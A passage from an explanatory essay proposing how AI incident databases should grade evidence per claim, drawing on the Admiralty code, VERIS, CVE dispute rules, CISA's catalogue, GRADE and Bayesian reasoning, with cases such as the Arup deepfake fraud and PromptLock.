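Coverage is low, so a small increase in it can cause a large rise in the count. If the AIID recorded 1% of harms in 2024, recording about 1.6% in 2025 would produce the whole rise from 233 to 362 with no extra harm. One editor's search through neglected newspapers could account for part of that increase in coverage. Growth in AI use is better evidence than the count that total harm went up. Chatbot use seems to have tripled, so harm per use would have had to fall by two-thirds for total harm from chatbots to stay the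 same.

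## What evidence should a database require?

A count of incidents can mix audited losses with rumours, and nobody can separate them afterwards unless each record shows how strong its evidence is. A database should therefore require little evidence to record a claim, but much more to label it confirmed. It should also grade the evidence for each claim in a record separately, because there can be excellent evidence that a fraud happened and hardly any that the criminals used AI.

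### What carries over from leak sites

Extortion groups' leak sites illustrate one mistake people make when they treat accusations as data, which is to assume that an unconfirmed claim is false. Few listed companies publicly confirm an attack, but about half of the Dutch listings matched private records. A tracker that deleted every unconfirmed listing would therefore lose many real attacks.

Another mistake is to treat repetition of a claim as further evidence for it. Some threat intelligence providers described 0APT as a sophisticated new group when they had little evidence beyond 0APT's own site, so their descriptions added no evidence that its victims were real. Including one such group's claims can also reverse a trend, as 0APT's did in Bitdefender's count for early 2026.

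In *What a leak-site post is and what its claims are actually worth*, Arve Kjoelen of the security company Barracuda recommends grading claims as claimed, corroborated or confirmed. This is a good start, but it has no grade for disproved claims. The victims 0APT invented would stay at "claimed" indefinitely, alongside real victims that had kept quiet.

Kjoelen also advises readers to treat the total number of listings as an upper bound on activity. It may be an upper bound on the number of true listings, but not on the number of attacks, because victims that pay quickly may never appear on a leak site. Kjoelen suggests watching how many of a group's claims get confirmed, but a group that attacks town halls will have more confirmed victims than an equally truthful group that attacks private companies.

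Breach listings are only partly comparable to reports of AI incidents. When a company confirms a breach, it confirms much of what a listing alleges. If the attackers also said they used an AI agent, the company may not know whether that is true. The use of AI is also harder to disprove than a breach, because finding no trace of AI is weak evidence that none was used.

The share of extortion groups' listings that are true can't be used to estimate the share of AI incident reports that are true either. These groups can profit directly from inventing victims, while most people who report harm from a chatbot or a robotaxi have no comparable reason to invent the event.

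### What existing standards grade

There is no shared standard of evidence for AI incidents, according to AI Investigations' site *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident, but AI Investigations points out that it doesn't cover how to establish the facts. In principle, someone could complete a report from a single mistaken news story.

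Other fields have parts of what AI incident databases are missing. Intelligence analysts in NATO countries use the Admiralty code, which the British naval intelligence chief John Godfrey reportedly devised around the time of the Second World War. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge.

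Analysts are supposed to rate the source (the letter) and the claim (the number) separately, so that a source's reputation doesn't affect how they judge the claim. 0APT's list of victims would now get E5, while its leak of KryBit's internal data, which turned out to be genuine, would get E1. A single credibility score for 0APT would be wrong for one of the two.

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a common format for describing security incidents. In *vcdb-merged.json*, the technical specification for a database that uses the format, an incident's status can be confirmed, suspected, near miss or false positive. Under Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), an incident remains suspected until the state's cyber security unit can determine otherwise, and it becomes a false positive if an investigation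 finds that nothing happened.

The status also lets analysts keep an event in the database without counting it. *1.10 Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a guide for incident responders, gives the example of a significant failed attack, which a team may want to remember but leave out of its totals.

VERIS has a separate confidence field, with options from high to none, for how certain the person filling it in is that the information about the incident is accurate. One rating therefore covers the whole record. A single rating wouldn't work for the JadePuffer attack, because Sysdig had strong evidence that an AI agent carried out the technical steps, but only the agent's own comment to suggest that it had copied the victim's data.

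The CVE Program gives publicly known software flaws a common identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow anyone who disagrees with a record to dispute it. An organisation that marks a record as disputed must add an explanation, and members of the programme must show both the mark and the explanation wherever they display the record. The mark can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

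In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE programme's board, found that 120 of 40,480 records for 2025 were in dispute in early January 2026, and that the programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute. That means about 13% of the disputed records had been rejected. The same calculation gives 12% for 2023 but 44% for 2024, so a dispute is a poor guide to whether a record is wrong.

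Only about 0.3% of the 2025 records had been tagged as disputed. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that disputing one may be too much trouble. Criticism reported by SecurityBrief US supports the second explanation, saying that software maintainers often fix a reported bug because that takes less effort than contesting the record, so questionable records stay in circulation.

The programme's leaders disagree about how to handle records that remain in dispute permanently. According to the minutes of a CVE Board meeting, one proposal was to have a group with varied perspectives make a final decision, but other members preferred to show readers both sides. For AI incidents, showing both sides makes sense when the evidence is evenly balanced, but it would be a mistake in a case like 0APT's, where editors have enough evidence to decide.

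CISA's catalogue of exploited software flaws sets a minimum standard for entry and doesn't grade entries. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each flaw to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it or tried to, and a clear remedy, such as an update. An attack on a decoy server counts as an attempt, but scanning, security research and demonstration code don't. An AI database with the same rule would exclude PromptLock, which was a demonstration, and include JadePuffer even if both of its targets had been decoys.

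Readers can't always check whether CISA has met its own standard. CISA said that attackers had exploited every flaw in its catalogue, but for some of them SecurityWeek found no public reports of attacks.

A strict minimum standard of evidence suits this catalogue because each entry creates work for agencies. ExecutiveGov reported that a recent directive uses four criteria to set how urgently agencies must fix a flaw, including whether it is in the catalogue. A false entry could therefore waste effort across the US government. A doubtful record in an AI incident database does much less damage, as long as nobody mistakes it for a confirmed one.

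Medical researchers use the GRADE system to rate how certain they are about the effects of a treatment, from high to very low. They rate each outcome separately, so a drug might have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and low-certainty evidence that it prolongs life. They also have to explain why they lowered a rating, for example because the trials were badly designed or because researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished. AI incident records also need a separate rating for each claim and reasons for any lowered rating, since one record usually contains several claims with evidence of very different quality.

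### A mark for each claim

The scheme below is a synthesis of these standards, and nobody has tested it. Editors would separately assess the six claims that a report of an incident usually makes, from whether the event happened to how large the harm was. Each claim would get one of four marks:

- Unconfirmed: the claim rests on the claimant's word alone.
- Corroborated: at least one source independent of the claimant supports it, but nobody has confirmed it.
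- Confirmed: the affected party has acknowledged it, or an official body or direct forensic evidence has established it.
- Refuted: evidence shows that it is false.

A database should limit its use of "confirmed" in two ways. It should accept people's confirmation only of what they were in a position to know. A company, for example, can confirm how much money it lost but often not what software the criminals used. The database should also count forensic evidence only if someone other than the claimant has examined it. Otherwise, any security firm could confirm its own discoveries.

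Next to each mark, the editor would record the source, what the source stands to gain, the date of the last review, and what evidence would change the mark. Atherton and McGregor already tell AIID editors to ask what would change a classification, as a safeguard against accepting weak allegations that fit their beliefs. If editors published the answer, someone with the missing evidence would know it mattered.

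The table applies the marks to four cases, one of them invented. In the invented case, an extortion group says it used an AI agent to steal two terabytes of data from a food manufacturer. A month later the manufacturer tells its employees that someone has stolen their data, but doesn't name the attackers or mention AI. For PromptLock, the marks apply to the mistaken claim that criminals had used the program against a victim.

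| Claim | Invented listing | PromptLock | Espionage report, November 2025 | Arup fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Confirmed | Refuted | Unconfirmed | Confirmed |
| Harm followed | Confirmed | Refuted | Unconfirmed | Confirmed |
| AI involvement | Unconfirmed | Confirmed for the program, but there was no attack | Unconfirmed | Corroborated |
| AI contribution | Unconfirmed | No harm to explain | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
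| Who was responsible | Unconfirmed | Refuted: academics made it | Unconfirmed | Nobody named |
| Size of the harm | Unconfirmed | No harm to measure | Unconfirmed | Confirmed |

The manufacturer's notice confirms the theft but not who did it or how. A different group could have stolen the data, and nothing in the notice supports the story about an AI agent. If the database had only one label for the whole record, it would list the incident as a confirmed AI-powered attack.

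Every claim in Anthropic's espionage report gets the same mark as the invented listing did on its first day. Anthropic is a much better source than an extortion group, because it can read its own logs and one of its managers repeated the main claims to Congress under oath. The marks don't show this difference, so the scheme has a separate entry for the source, as the Admiralty code does. If one of the targets acknowledged an intrusion that matched Anthropic's account, the intrusion would be confirmed, but Claude's share of the work would remain unconfirmed until someone outside Anthropic had examined the sessions.

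For the Arup fraud, the full entry on AI involvement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fraudsters used AI to imitate the faces and voices of Arup's executives |
| Mark | Corroborated |
| Sources | Arup's spokesperson, May 2024; Hong Kong police, in the government's reply of June 2024 |
| Interests | A sophisticated deception makes Arup look less careless; a growing threat can justify police budgets |
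| Last review | 5 December 2026 |
| What would raise the mark | An independent technical examination of the video |
| What would lower it | Evidence that the police only repeated what Arup told them, or that the fraudsters had edited genuine footage without AI |

Whether AI contributed to an incident will often stay unconfirmed, so editors should also grade how likely it is, as drug regulators do for suspected side effects. "Probable" seems right for the Arup case, because the employee was suspicious of the first message and paid only after seeing familiar faces on the call.

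### Independence, reviews and corrections

Two sources are independent only if they learned of the fact in different ways. An editor should trace each report to the origin of its information and count that origin once. The four news outlets that covered the Arup fraud would count as two sources at most, and most reports on the espionage campaign would add nothing to Anthropic's own account.

Unconfirmed claims need review dates because confirmation often takes months. Reviews after six months and after a year would catch many late confirmations. After that, editors could wait for new evidence.

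A public log should list every change to a mark, with the date, the old and new marks, and the reason. Refuted records should also stay visible, outside the totals, so that people who read the original story can find out it was wrong. The CVE Program does this with rejected records, as CISA explains. But a CVE record shows only its current state, so without a log of changes, Beardsley had to write a program to search old versions of the files for records that were rejected after publication.

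Databases should publish each statistic twice, once for all records that nobody has refuted and once for confirmed records only. An AI incident should count as confirmed only if the event, the harm and the AI involvement are all confirmed. Otherwise the invented attack on the food manufacturer would count.

Suppose a database has 100 records for one year and 150 for the next, with 40 confirmed in each. The extra 50 could be rumours or real incidents that nobody has confirmed yet. Comparing the records for each year after the same delay, such as twelve months after the year ended, would remove much of the effect of late confirmation. If the confirmations are correct, the confirmed count is a minimum for the true number of incidents, but the total isn't a maximum because it leaves out unreported incidents.

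### Ten articles and two sources

Bayes' rule shows how much each new piece of evidence should change an editor's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers used an AI agent in a particular breach, or odds of 1 to 4. A security company then issues a press release saying they did. If the company would issue such a release in 60% of cases where the claim was true and 20% of cases where it was false, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

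Ten news sites then rewrite the press release without checking it. They would have done this whether or not the claim was true, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 43%. An editor who wrongly treated the articles as ten independent sources, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the original odds by 3 ten times and get odds of about 14,762 to 1, making the claim seem nearly certain.

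Now suppose no news site covers the story, but investigators hired by the victim examine different evidence and independently reach the same conclusion as the security company. If their finding also has a ratio of 3, the odds are 1/4 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 4, and the probability is 69%, which is higher than it was with the press release and ten copies of it.

Journalists can add evidence if they check the story. Suppose each of the ten would drop a false story 10% of the time and never drop a true one. Each published article then has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If the journalists all check in different ways, their articles have a combined ratio of about 2.9, which raises the probability from 43% to 68%. If they all phone the same spokesperson, they have made only one check, and the probability rises to about 45%.

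The formula also shows why editors should note a source's interests. If a gang would list a company as a victim whether or not it had breached the company, the listing is no evidence of a breach. An admission from a company with good reason to deny an attack is much stronger evidence, because few companies would confess to an attack that never happened. If the admission had a likelihood ratio of 50, it would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 93%.

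These ratios are invented, and editors will rarely know the real ones. But editors can still ask whether a source would have been less likely to report the claim if it were false. If not, the source adds no evidence for the claim.

### People without lawyers or press coverage

Incidents are much easier to confirm in some places than in others. A worker fired because of a faulty algorithm might have no lawyer, no local newspaper willing to cover the case and no regulator to complain to. A database that required a court ruling or a company's admission would leave out this worker's case.

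The existing databases already cover incidents unevenly. Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 entries in the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024 were listed under the United States alone, compared with 21 under India. Differences in AI use may explain part of this gap, but differences in press coverage probably explain some too. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID may underrepresent harm to marginalised groups and harm inside private organisations.

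A database can grade weak records instead of excluding them. The worker's own account would be enough to open a record, with its claims marked as unconfirmed. Corroboration could come from a union with access to the dismissal records or a former manager who had seen how the algorithm worked, so it wouldn't require a lawyer or a journalist.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because anyone who looks only at confirmed records will still miss the worker. Publishing both sets of statistics would help, especially if the database broke down its unconfirmed records by country and type of harm. Readers could then see where confirmation was scarce, and editors could spend more time seeking corroboration there.

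Grades are also useless if people don't see them. SecurityBrief US quoted a critic of the CVE system as saying it was "producing noise that organisations mistake for signals". An AI incident database should store its grades as separate data fields and include them in every download, because people who reuse the data can easily lose the hedges in its titles.

Accusations against named people or companies are a reasonable exception to the low bar for entry, because a false one can do serious damage. An editor could record the event immediately but withhold the name until an independent source supported the accusation or it appeared in a public document, such as a court filing. This would delay some true accusations, particularly against companies that nobody can afford to sue, but readers would still learn about the harm.

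### The cost to volunteers

Checking reports takes time that small databases may not have. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, counts 6,173 reports that people reviewed for the AIID over eight years, and describes them as "6,173 debates". That averages about two reports a day. Detailed annotation has been harder to keep up. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024, annotators had applied a classification of harms to only 214 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents, although the classification's designers meant it partly as a demonstration.

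If grading a record takes 15 minutes, the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July 2026 would take 37 hours, or a little under three hours a week. The 1,460 incidents it held in spring 2026 would take 365 hours, about nine weeks of full-time work. The OECD's monitor grew by roughly 5,000 entries in about half a year, and grading those would take 1,250 hours, more than one full-time employee could work in that time. Grading new AIID records is therefore manageable, but grading the old ones would be a substantial project, and the OECD would need paid staff or much better software.

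Volunteers could start by grading only whether the event happened and whether AI was involved. They should leave the other four claims blank, because readers could take "unconfirmed" to mean somebody had looked for support and found none. Software could flag articles that quote the same press release, which would save editors much of the work of tracing sources. Atherton and McGregor already require editors to open the original source before relying on a quotation or date from an AI tool, and the same rule should apply to this software.

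Editors could start by checking a random sample of older records. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. If an auditor checked 100 random records and found errors in 20, the share of all older records with errors would probably be between 13% and 29%. That range would be precise enough for editors to decide whether the rest needed urgent attention.

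### Companies that refuse to comment

If a database required confirmation, a company could often keep an incident out by neither confirming nor denying it. If the database graded the evidence instead, the record would stay, and other people could corroborate it without the company's help. Editors should ask the company to respond by a certain date, and note in the record if it doesn't.

A company's silence about an accusation is weak evidence in either direction. If 80% of companies would say nothing about a true accusation, and 90% would say nothing about a false one because they didn't want to repeat it, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89. Silence would then lower the probability that the accusation is true from 50% to only 47%.

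A reasoned denial deserves more weight, and the CVE Program's rules are a useful model for handling one. Its earlier policy (CVE Program, 2022) required anyone disputing a record to document their reasons. The organisation responsible for the record had three business days to acknowledge the dispute and normally another five to decide whether it was valid. If the evidence couldn't settle the disagreement, the record could stay public with a disputed tag. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a newer version of the policy, in effect since July 2025, but requiring reasons and setting deadlines would still suit an AI database well.

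Other parts of the CVE system would suit an AI incident database less well. The CVE Program authorises many software makers to publish CVE records and gives them the first opportunity to do so for flaws in their own products. An AI developer with the same privilege could influence how the database described harm that the developer might be sued over. The CVE Program also tells the other organisations that publish records to accept a software maker's finding that a flaw exists. An AI database could likewise accept a company's admission of an incident but still ask for evidence when a company denies one.

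Companies could still lower their counts of confirmed incidents by staying silent. A company that investigated its failures and published the results could appear to have a worse record than a rival that disclosed nothing. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they can account for exposure and biases in coverage. That advice would matter even more for counts of confirmed incidents, since ranking companies by them would give companies a reason to stop confirming incidents.
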